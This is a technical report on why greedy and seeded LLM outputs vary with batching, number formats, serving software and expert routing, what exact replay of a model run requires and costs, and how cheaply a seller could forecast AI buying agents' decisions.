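Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The other differences came later. When the kernels (the programs that carry out each operation on the chip) were designed to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

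A predictor could have forecast the next words where the outputs first differed with 99.2% accuracy, but no single forecast of the complete text could have been right more than 7.8% of the time. The experiment used only one prompt, and it doesn't show how often the differences between outputs would have changed a decision.

A test with only a few runs can miss these differences or exaggerate how common they are. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128 prompts. Only the batch of 8 gave a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated all the runs five times, Qwen3-8B gave the same text every time. The original result shows that changing the batch can change a greedy answer, but not how often this happens or which batch sizes are risky. Verma also didn't record how close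 the top two tokens were where the texts split, so a near-tie is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for that case.

### Keeping the order fixed

The kernels that made all 1,000 answers match are batch-invariant, which means a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers.

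The simplest is normalization, which rescales a token's activations using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes a token's whole sum of squares on one core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches run quickly anyway.

To multiply matrices, the software divides the table of results into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. When the batch is small, standard libraries either split each sum between cores or use a different chip instruction, which may add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch size, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's standard library.

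Attention is the hardest of the three because it combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. Standard software splits these sums into as many parts as it needs to keep the chip busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four parts, each part covers 250 tokens. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the parts instead, so the same 1,000 tokens make three parts of 256 and one of 232, regardless of the load. The lab's software also puts new tokens into the same store as the earlier ones before it starts adding. Otherwise, the order of addition would depend on how many tokens were already there.

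Thinking Machines Lab timed Qwen3-8B generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The default software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than the default.

Batch invariance can also occur by accident. For a small Qwen model, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two logits at about 55% of steps when texts were 256 tokens long. At 512 tokens, it changed nothing at any of the three batch sizes they tried. At 384 tokens, the gap stayed the same in a batch of 32 but not in batches of 8 or 16. Someone who tests a model with prompts of only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that it always gives the same output for the same prompt.

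### Number formats, chips and other settings

The size of the numerical noise depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the same model's results when an input was processed alone and in a batch of 32, over 32,640 steps in each format.

| Format | Bits that store the digits | Smallest change in the logit gap | Steps where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
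| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Each extra bit of precision halves the distance between neighboring numbers. The smallest change in bfloat16 was 8 (2³) times that in float16, which was 8,192 (2¹³) times that in float32.

Yuan and colleagues measured how this noise affects test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, GPU counts of two and four, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The tests were AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows the standard deviation of each bfloat16 result across the 12 set-ups.

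| Model | AIME accuracy, in points | MATH500 accuracy, in points | Length of an AIME answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 |

The reasoning models varied much more on AIME, in both accuracy and answer length. Part of the difference in length comes from the answer limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points in accuracy amounts to only a little under three problems. In float32, AIME scores and answer lengths did not vary.

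The type and number of chips matter because they also affect how the software splits up the sums. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S.

Studies disagree about whether large or small batches cause more variation. Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller batches, while Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found more with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64. A predictor therefore can't assume that answers are more repeatable on a quiet server than on a busy one.

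Other server settings can have large effects even when the batch doesn't change. Verma found that switching between two widely used programs for calculating attention changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers to math questions, depending on the model. Verma also repeated the test on one model without switching programs, and fewer than 1% of its answers changed.

With prefix caching, the server stores intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. In similar tests, this changed the text of 30% to 52% of answers. A predictor who sends the same prompt twice could get different answers, because the server may calculate everything the first time and use stored results the second time.

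### Experts and routing

In many large models, called mixtures of experts, each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Rounding can cause a larger change in these models because, when two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can send the token to a different expert with different weights.

Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested this in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adds the outputs of six routed experts for each token. Zhu tried all 720 orders of adding them at one layer and one token, without changing the rest of the calculation. The orders fell into 360 groups, and those within each group had the same numerical structure. After a Chinese prompt that means "A friend called yesterday", the model's story was about layoffs in 202 groups, hiring in 113 and something else in 45.

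This experiment ran on an ordinary processor, so the order of addition can change what a story is about even without a GPU. However, Zhu obtained these results by changing how the software rounds the experts' outputs. With rounding that matched the model's normal behavior, changing the order did not change the text in any of the 192 runs. The experiment therefore shows that such changes are possible, but not that they are common in real use.

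Verma found that mixture-of-experts models gave at least as many different texts as ordinary models across repeated batch tests. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8 different texts, compared with one or two for the Qwen models. But the models also differed in size, family and software, and Verma didn't record which experts the models used, so the extra variation may have another cause.

### When noise can reverse a choice

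Whether numerical noise can change a decision depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the support agent must write either "approve" or "deny" as its next token, and every other token has a negligible probability. If g is the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "deny", the softmax formula at temperature 1 simplifies to

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

Suppose also that rounding can raise or lower each logit by up to 0.1. In the worst case, one logit rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, which changes the gap by 0.2.

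| Gap without noise | P(approve) without noise | Range with noise | Can greedy decoding switch to "deny"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% to 57.4% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 57.4% to 66.8% | No |
| 1 | 73.1% | 69.0% to 76.9% | No |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.2% to 99.5% | No |

Under greedy decoding, the noise can reverse the choice only if the gap is at most 0.2, where the probability of "approve" is at most about 55%. With sampling, the noise can change the choice at larger gaps too, even with a fixed seed. For example, if the gap is 1 and the random draw is 0.75, the agent approves the refund when noise raises the probability of "approve" to 76.9% and denies it when noise lowers that probability to 69.0%.

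The assumed noise is realistic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, in one small model running in bfloat16, batching changed the gap by at most 0.375 at 99.9% of steps and left it unchanged at about half of all steps. In a float16 test, the top token changed 62 times, always at steps where the gap was below 0.05, although only 4.3% of steps had a gap that small.

Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities. They ran four models 50 times on each of ten questions with different batch sizes and chips. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 10% and 90%, and very little when they were close to 0% or 100%. The noise in the logits was about the same at all probabilities, so the difference comes from the softmax formula, as in the table. Fu and colleagues suggest that a predictor could estimate how vulnerable an answer is to this noise from the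 token probabilities in a single run.

### Why long reasoning is more exposed

Every token in a reasoning trace is another chance for a near tie. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a batch-invariant reference and found that the next token differed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps when the preceding text was identical. For Llama 3.1 8B on math problems, the rate was 0.48%. At that rate, if steps were independent, at least one token would change in 5% of 10-token answers, 38% of 100-token answers and 99% of 1,000-token answers.

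Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors build up as the model writes. However, Chu and colleagues found no measurable buildup in the model's stored intermediate results. The differences stayed small until they jumped at the first changed token. Long answers may therefore diverge mainly because they contain more near ties between the top two tokens. Yuan and colleagues found that such near ties were common in the reasoning models they tested.

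A large probability gap at the final decision is weaker evidence that the decision will repeat, because one changed token can change the rest of the trace. One trace might end with a 99% probability of approving a refund, while another that split from it 2,000 tokens earlier ends with a 99% probability of denying it. A predictor who looked only at the last token would think that noise would not change either decision.

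### Changed wording and changed decisions

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They checked separately whether the text and the answers matched across runs. The table shows how often all ten runs matched for GPT-4o on four of the sets, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

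| Questions | Identical text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The text on the logic questions often changed, but the answer almost never did. On half of the college mathematics questions, the answer changed at least once. Because this test strictly requires all ten runs to agree, someone who runs the model once would match another single run more often than these figures suggest. Longer outputs tended to have less stable text and answers.

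These models are old. Atil and colleagues couldn't identify the causes of the variation because they couldn't see how the providers ran the closed models. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up generation, its outputs were identical every time.

Verma tested each of three models on 1,000 grade-school math problems, with and without prefix caching. Turning caching on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of all answers went from right to wrong, and about 1.1% to 2.9% went from wrong to right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Verma did not make the same comparison for different batch sizes.

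In data-processing tasks such as answering questions about documents, decisions can be more stable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the text differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, but another model judged the outputs equivalent more than 99% of the time.

Judgments about quality seem to vary more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two models that evaluate other models' answers. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini reversed its verdict 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 13.9%. At temperature 0, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%. GPT-4.1-mini's reversals at temperature 0 occurred on 7 of 29 questions, one of which had a reversal rate of 50%. So even when the average rate is low, a few decisions can be impossible to predict reliably.

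Rewording the prompt can have a larger effect than this noise. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a model acting as a judge gave the same labels 93% to 97% of the time in repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.90 to 0.95 between these runs, but only 0.68 to 0.72 between the original prompt and a reworded one with the same meaning. Predictors who don't know the exact prompt may therefore improve their predictions more by finding it out than by controlling the noise.

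The most direct evidence that batching can change a decision comes from refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave models the same prompts under different batch conditions, with greedy decoding, and checked whether they switched between refusing and complying. In the first study, on three small models, automatic scoring found a change in 0.51% of the safety results. But a reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were the same refusal in different words. Kadadekar's corrected estimate is about 0.16%.

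A larger study of 15 models found rates of change from 0% to 2.39%, depending on the model. Scoring was automatic, so some of these changes may be only in wording. The models whose text changed most under batching also tended to change their decisions most (correlation 0.91). A predictor can use differences in wording, which are common and easy to measure, to identify models whose decisions need more testing.

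Kadadekar then reran 55 of the cases in which a score had changed. The score changed again in 22 of them with the standard software and in none with batch-invariant kernels, where every text also matched. This supports batching as the cause in these cases, but Kadadekar had selected them because they had already changed once, and all of them came from models of 1 to 3 billion parameters running on one type of chip.

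## What an exact replay requires and what it costs

Batch-invariant kernels keep other people's requests from changing a model's scores, but a replay can still fail if the copy receives a different prompt, draws different random numbers or gets a different result from a tool. To reproduce a particular run, a predictor has to match everything that could have affected it.

### What has to match

| What must match | Who usually has it | How a mismatch shows |
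|---|---|---|
| The weights and the number format that stores them | The provider, or anyone if the weights are public | A small share of tokens differ all through the text |
| The full prompt, with hidden instructions, earlier messages and stored memory | The company that runs the application, and the provider for any text its software adds | The texts often differ from the first few words, even at temperature zero |
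| Tool results | Whoever runs the agent, if they keep a log | The runs match until a tool returns something different |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Whoever sends the request, and the provider for default settings | The original run contains tokens that the replay's settings rule out, or its choices are too varied or too uniform |
| The seed | Whoever sends the request, if the service accepts a seed | The runs agree on obvious tokens and differ where several were likely |
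| The serving software and the type and number of chips | The provider | The runs match for a long stretch, then split at a near tie |

The prompt is easy to get wrong because the provider's software adds text that the user doesn't see. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested five companies that host the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and compared the replies with their own copy's choices. Of the three companies whose replies differed most, two, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were formatting the prompts with an older template that included an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

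A software mismatch can be harder to notice, because each program may give consistent results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 78.62% of a set of grade-school math problems when run on a program called SGLang and 74.07% on another called LMDeploy. Neither score varied between runs, so repeating the test on one program would not have revealed the difference. For Llama 3.1 8B, scores on four programs differed by at most 0.22 points.

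A replay also needs information that may not exist before the decision. If the service picks a new seed when the customer writes in, or the agent looks up an order that the customer hasn't placed yet, the predictor can only replay the run afterward. To use a replay as a forecast, the predictor has to set the seed and the tool results in advance, as someone could in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem, where the participant is a program.

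### Serving the same answer twice

SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, both have a mode that uses batch-invariant kernels. Operators have to turn it on for the original run as well as the replay, because a predictor usually can't recreate the batch that an ordinary run was in. A firm that wants to be able to replay any past decision therefore has to use this mode for every decision, which makes its service slower.

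LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a test of SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS ran prompts that began with the same text 50 times in random batches. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode always produced one. vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*, which lists the models that vLLM's developers have tested. The page warns that the mode may reduce performance but gives no figure.

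Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, propose a method that uses the slower computation only for checking. It works much like speculative decoding, except that the same model writes the draft and checks it:

1. The model generates tokens at full speed, in whatever batches the server happens to form.
2. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 32, the model processes them again in one pass. This pass always has the same size, so it always adds numbers in the same order.
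3. If the check agrees with the first 20 tokens and not the next, LLM-42 keeps those 20, takes the check's choice for the 21st and discards the other 11.
4. The intermediate results from the check replace those from the fast run, so that small errors can't affect later tokens.

The user sees only tokens that have passed the check. Most tokens pass, because the fast run differs from the check only by rounding. When Gond and colleagues required repeatable answers for all 4,096 requests in each of eight workloads, LLM-42 regenerated between 0% and 11% of tokens. Longer windows make checking more efficient per token but waste more work when a token fails. In a test with requests arriving over time, the regenerated share rose from 6.8% with 32-token windows to 46.4% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

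Another approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the batch size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoRun* that most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch.

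The table compares each system with ordinary serving on the same model and hardware.

| System | Test | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 256 requests, at three text lengths | 24% to 55% more time | LMSYS |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Eight workloads of 4,096 requests | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 11 requests, one of which must be repeatable | 56% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
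| LLM-42 | The same 11 requests | 2% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | One generation step for 32 requests | 88.4 ms instead of 19.4 ms | Zhao and colleagues |
| CoRun | The same step | 32.6 ms instead of 19.4 ms | Zhao and colleagues |
| BlockLock | Batches of four | 5.4% to 6.9% more time | *BlockLock* |

LMSYS found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% more time on average with the two faster of three attention programs. *BlockLock* reports that vLLM's deterministic mode takes more than twice the usual time, and Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced the number of tokens per second by up to 74%.

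The test with 11 requests shows the advantage of LLM-42 when few answers need to be repeatable. SGLang's mode slows down every request in the batch to make one answer repeatable, whereas LLM-42 checks only that request. Even when every answer had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. But a firm has to choose which requests to check before it knows which decisions someone will dispute.

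CoRun suits a predictor who runs thousands of cases at once, because real requests then fill most of the 256 places. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded batch had more than 64 places.

### Gaps in the deterministic modes

Besides varying how it batches requests, a server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes or reuse stored results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of deterministic serving, under which the same prompt and the same random draws must give exactly the same logits at every position, however the server schedules the work.

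Qin and colleagues tested the SGLang and vLLM modes against this definition, each with two attention programs. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with the Triton attention program, matched in every comparison that changed the batch. But it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between the logits from generating a text token by token and those from processing the finished text at once. On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every kind of test. Changing the batch left the logits identical in only 65% to 86% of comparisons.

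A mismatch in this test can be as small as a difference in the last digit of one logit, so the results don't show how often the text would change. Gemma 3 is also missing from vLLM's list of tested models. Still, an operator should test any of these modes on the model in question before relying on the mode for replays.

Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also give computer-checked proofs that its scheduling and its kernels preserve the logits. Vosti runs on one GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models. In a simulated set of long conversations, it was faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

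### Ten thousand matching runs

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built to settle disputes by replay. An operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. If someone challenges the answer, other participants rerun the request and compare the results byte for byte. The operator loses a deposit if its answer doesn't match. The request specifies the software package, chip type, driver version, sampling settings and seed. It can also include a cryptographic fingerprint of any documents or tool outputs in the prompt.

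To test repeatability, Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips. They hashed each run's prompt, logits and tokens, producing a short code that changes if any of the data changes. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. The outputs also stayed identical when they varied the batch size by 20% or ran other work on the same chips. Faulty memory had caused some differences earlier in testing, but these stopped when they turned on error correction.

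Between an H100 and an older A100, the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷, and no run matched exactly. Because the hash includes the logits, two runs can fail to match even if the model wrote the same text. A difference this small can change a greedy choice only if the top two logits are almost exactly equal. But EigenAI compares bytes, so any difference counts as a failure, and it therefore requires the same type of chip for the original run and the replay.

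Generation with the fixed order of computation was only 1.8% slower than with Nvidia's standard library on the same chip. This figure doesn't show how EigenAI's speed compares with that of SGLang or vLLM. The service also can't yet fully replay agents that use tools, which would require a signed log of every call.

### Replaying a random choice

At temperatures above zero, the replay has to reproduce the random draws too. Karvonen and colleagues note that most current serving programs, including vLLM, don't use the single random number per token described earlier. They use Gumbel-max sampling, which is more efficient on GPUs. It adds random noise to every token's logit and picks the highest total:

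chosen token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and uᵢ is a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1, generated separately for each token. The double logarithm gives the noise a Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the method becomes greedy decoding.

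Suppose the seed gives the following numbers for the refund agent at T = 1.

| Next action | Logit | Random number | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 2.31 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 2.85 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The agent escalates the case, although looking up the order was three times as likely. Anyone with the same logits and seed gets the same result. Rounding errors of up to 0.1 in each logit wouldn't change that result, because escalating leads by 0.54.

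An exact replay also requires knowing how the software turns the seed into noise, since another program may use the same seed differently. The noise must not depend on the request's place in the batch. PyTorch's standard sampling function doesn't guarantee this, so for SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS replaced it with a function that calculates the noise from a hash of the seed. With this function, the same input and seed always give the same token.

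### Checking a text and predicting it

Karvonen and colleagues use a shared seed to check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and the provider's finished text in a single pass, which gives the logits for the next token at each position. At each position, the verifier adds the noise from the seed to the logits, finds the token its copy would have chosen, and compares it with the token in the text.

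They tested this at temperature 1 on up to about a million tokens per set-up. The verifier ran vLLM on an H200 chip. The table shows the share of tokens that matched when the provider's set-up was the same as the verifier's or differed in one respect.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| A100 chip | 99% | 99% | 97% |
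| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens matched in legitimate set-ups, though Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, fell below that on different chips or software. Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of tokens matched, because most tokens are easy to predict. A high match rate alone therefore doesn't show that a replay used the right settings.

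The size of each mismatch is more informative. To measure it, the verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. In the refund example, if the record contained "look up the order", the difference would be 0.54. Rounding mostly produces differences near zero, while a wrong seed produces many large ones. By averaging these differences, Karvonen and colleagues could reliably detect a wrong seed or 4-bit compression within 100 to 500 tokens for the two 8-billion-parameter models.

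These match rates are not the accuracy of a forecast, because the verifier always has the provider's actual text up to that point. If one token differs, the verifier still checks the next one against the correct preceding text. A predictor who has to generate the text continues from the wrong token, and the rest of the text may then be different. If each token independently has a 2% chance of a mismatch, the chance of reproducing 500 tokens exactly is

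0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

With a mismatch rate of 0.1%, close to the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B on identical set-ups, the chance of an exact match would be 61%. Real mismatches are probably not independent. If they cluster in certain texts, more texts will match exactly than this calculation suggests.

Checking is also faster than predicting, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel. In practice, this is three to five times as fast as generating them in order. The verifier can also tolerate a few mismatches, since it only has to check whether the whole text is consistent with the claimed set-up.

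If a predictor only needs the decision, the replay has to follow the original closely only until then. At a 2% mismatch rate, the first mismatch comes after about 50 tokens on average. A decision in the first few tokens is therefore easy to replay, but a replay of a 3,000-token reasoning trace will almost certainly depart from the original before the decision. Many departures change only the wording, but one that changes the reasoning makes the replay more like a new run with its own random draws. Forecasting the model's most common decision over several runs may then be more accurate than using the replay.

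### What an outsider can reproduce

Outsiders who use a hosted model control few of the things a replay has to match. Some services let the user set a temperature or a seed. OpenAI published a guide in 2023 to a seed setting meant to make outputs more consistent, and EigenAI's service records the seed and a description of the software and chips with each answer. But some reasoning models reject a temperature of zero, and Anthropic doesn't promise identical outputs even at that setting.

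A seed setting fixes the random draws, but the logits can still vary with the batch. When Atil and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, the hosted models they tested still varied in some of their answers. To promise exact repetition, a provider would also have to specify the software, the chips and the order of computation, and tell users when it changed any of them.

If a model's weights are public, an outsider can run it on their own hardware in a deterministic mode and replay those runs exactly. Replaying a hosted run also requires the provider's seed, sampling method and hidden prompt text. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can replay a run independently, so the provider has to do it or give an auditor the necessary access.

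An outsider can usually estimate how often the model makes each decision by sampling. Sending the same prompt to the same service 100 times gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Variation caused by batching is not a problem here, because the run being predicted is subject to the same kind of variation. The samples should come from the same provider as the target, though. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of companies hosting the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools.

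Sampling is enough to estimate how often a model does something, or to predict a choice it nearly always makes. If an agent approves a certain kind of refund 95% of the time, always predicting approval is right 95% of the time, and a perfect replay could improve accuracy by only 5 percentage points. If the agent approves 55% of the time, a perfect replay could improve accuracy by 45 points. A replay is also necessary to check what happened in one particular run, such as whether the agent denied a customer's claim or someone altered the record afterward. More samples can't settle that question if the model sometimes approves such claims and sometimes denies them.

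## Weighing the cost of a forecast against its value

A forecast is valuable to a predictor only if it might change what the predictor does. Its value is how much more the predictor gains by acting on it than by making the best choice without it. Newcomb's problem specifies what the agent can win but not what the predictor gains by being right. In trade with AI agents, the predictor's gain is often easy to calculate.

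### A seller with two prices

Suppose a seller deals with buying agents, which are language models that shop for their owners. The agents always accept a low price, which earns the seller $3 per sale. A high price earns $6 per sale, but half the agents refuse it and leave. Without a forecast, the seller averages $3 per agent at either price.

Suppose also that the seller can forecast which agents would accept the high price. The forecast has the same accuracy, q, for agents that would accept and for agents that would refuse. The seller charges the high price if the forecast is "accept" and the low price if it is "refuse". Half the agents then see the high price, and a share q of them accept it. The average earnings per deal are

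0.5 × 6q + 0.5 × 3 = 3q + 1.5,

which is 3q − 1.5 more than the seller could earn without the forecast. An accuracy of 50% adds nothing, 80% adds $0.90 per deal and 100% adds $1.50. A perfect simulation is therefore worth at most $0.60 more than a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, which is about the accuracy of the formulas that Freedman and Toni fitted to past choices.

Whether the seller gains at the buyers' expense depends on what it would charge without a forecast. If it would charge everyone the low price, a perfect forecast makes half the agents pay $3 more, and the seller's whole gain is their loss. If it would charge everyone the high price, the gain comes from sales to agents that would otherwise have left, and nobody pays more.

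The same forecast could be worthless in another market. If the agents accepted the high price 90% of the time, a seller who always charged it would earn $5.40 per deal. Acting on an 80% accurate forecast would earn only $5.10, so the seller should ignore it, although a perfect forecast would still add $0.30. A forecast's value also depends on the profit per sale. If the high price earned $4 instead of $6, charging it would be worthwhile only when an agent was more than 75% likely to accept. At that profit, a 70% accurate forecast would be worthless in the original market, where half the agents accept.

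For a predictor with many deals, the net value of a forecasting method is

n × (g − c) − F,

where n is the number of deals, g is the gain per deal, c is the cost of each forecast, and F is the fixed cost of building the predictor.

### Model prices in November 2026

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, a quarter as much for GPT-6.2 Sol, and far less for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

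| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Suppose the buying agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2, reads an offer of 2,000 tokens and writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides. At these prices, a full simulation costs $0.016 for the input and $0.12 for the output, or $0.136 in total. Running GPT-6 Luna as a proxy on the same number of tokens costs $0.0017, or one-eightieth as much.

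The next table shows what each method would add per deal after subtracting its cost, assuming the proxy is right 80% of the time. The last column divides the seller's earnings by ten.

| Method | Accuracy | Net gain if the prices earn $3 and $6 | Net gain if they earn $0.30 and $0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 80% | $0.898 | $0.088 |
| Full simulation of an agent that always decides the same way | 100% | $1.364 | $0.014 |
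| One full simulation of an agent that makes its usual decision 90% of the time | 82% | $0.824 | −$0.040 |

If the agent always decides the same way, the simulation is better at the higher stakes and the proxy is better at the lower ones. The two are equally good when the low price earns about $0.67 and the high price $1.34.

Randomness in the agent's decisions can make the proxy the better choice even at the higher stakes. If an agent makes its usual decision 90% of the time, two runs will match only 82% of the time, so one simulation is barely more accurate than the proxy and costs much more. Taking the majority of three runs raises the accuracy to 88%, but the extra runs cost more than the improvement is worth.

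The length of the run matters as much as the stakes. With $3 and $6 at stake, a perfect simulation is better than a free forecast that is 80% accurate only if the agent writes fewer than about 15,000 tokens. Beyond about 37,000 tokens, the simulation costs more than the $1.50 of value it could add.

Agents that use tools also reread their input at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and rereads 100,000 tokens at each one processes 5 million input tokens. Those tokens would cost $40 at the full price of either large model. At the cached price, they would cost $1 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $2 for GPT-6.2 Astra, plus the cost of storing the text and generating the output. Simulating an agent may therefore make sense only if the predictor can use the cache.

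A predictor who can wait pays less. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background requests with an eight-hour window. A seller who needs the forecast during a live negotiation may have to pay more. Anthropic, for example, charges double for a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. The slowdown from deterministic serving costs the seller little by comparison. If it added 50% to the cost of a simulation, the seller would pay about 7 cents more per deal.

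A predictor with a high fixed cost is worth buying only if it will be used in many deals. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $26,000 to collect the training data for their specialized predictors. If a seller spent that much to raise the accuracy of a forecast from 80% to 90%, the seller would gain $0.30 per deal and recover the cost after about 87,000 deals. If the stakes were a tenth as large, it would take about 870,000 deals. Asking a model hundreds of questions about its behavior also makes sense only if the answers are useful in many deals.

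Small models are so cheap that further price cuts hardly affect these comparisons. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from July 30, 2026. OpenAI later priced GPT-6 Luna at half that for input and less than half for output, which would save the seller about a fifth of a cent per forecast. Price cuts for large models matter more. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost 20% less than their predecessors, so simulation is now worth its price at stakes about 20% lower than before.

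All of this assumes that the seller has the agent's full prompt, including any private instructions from its owner, such as a maximum price.

### An offer that turns accuracy into money

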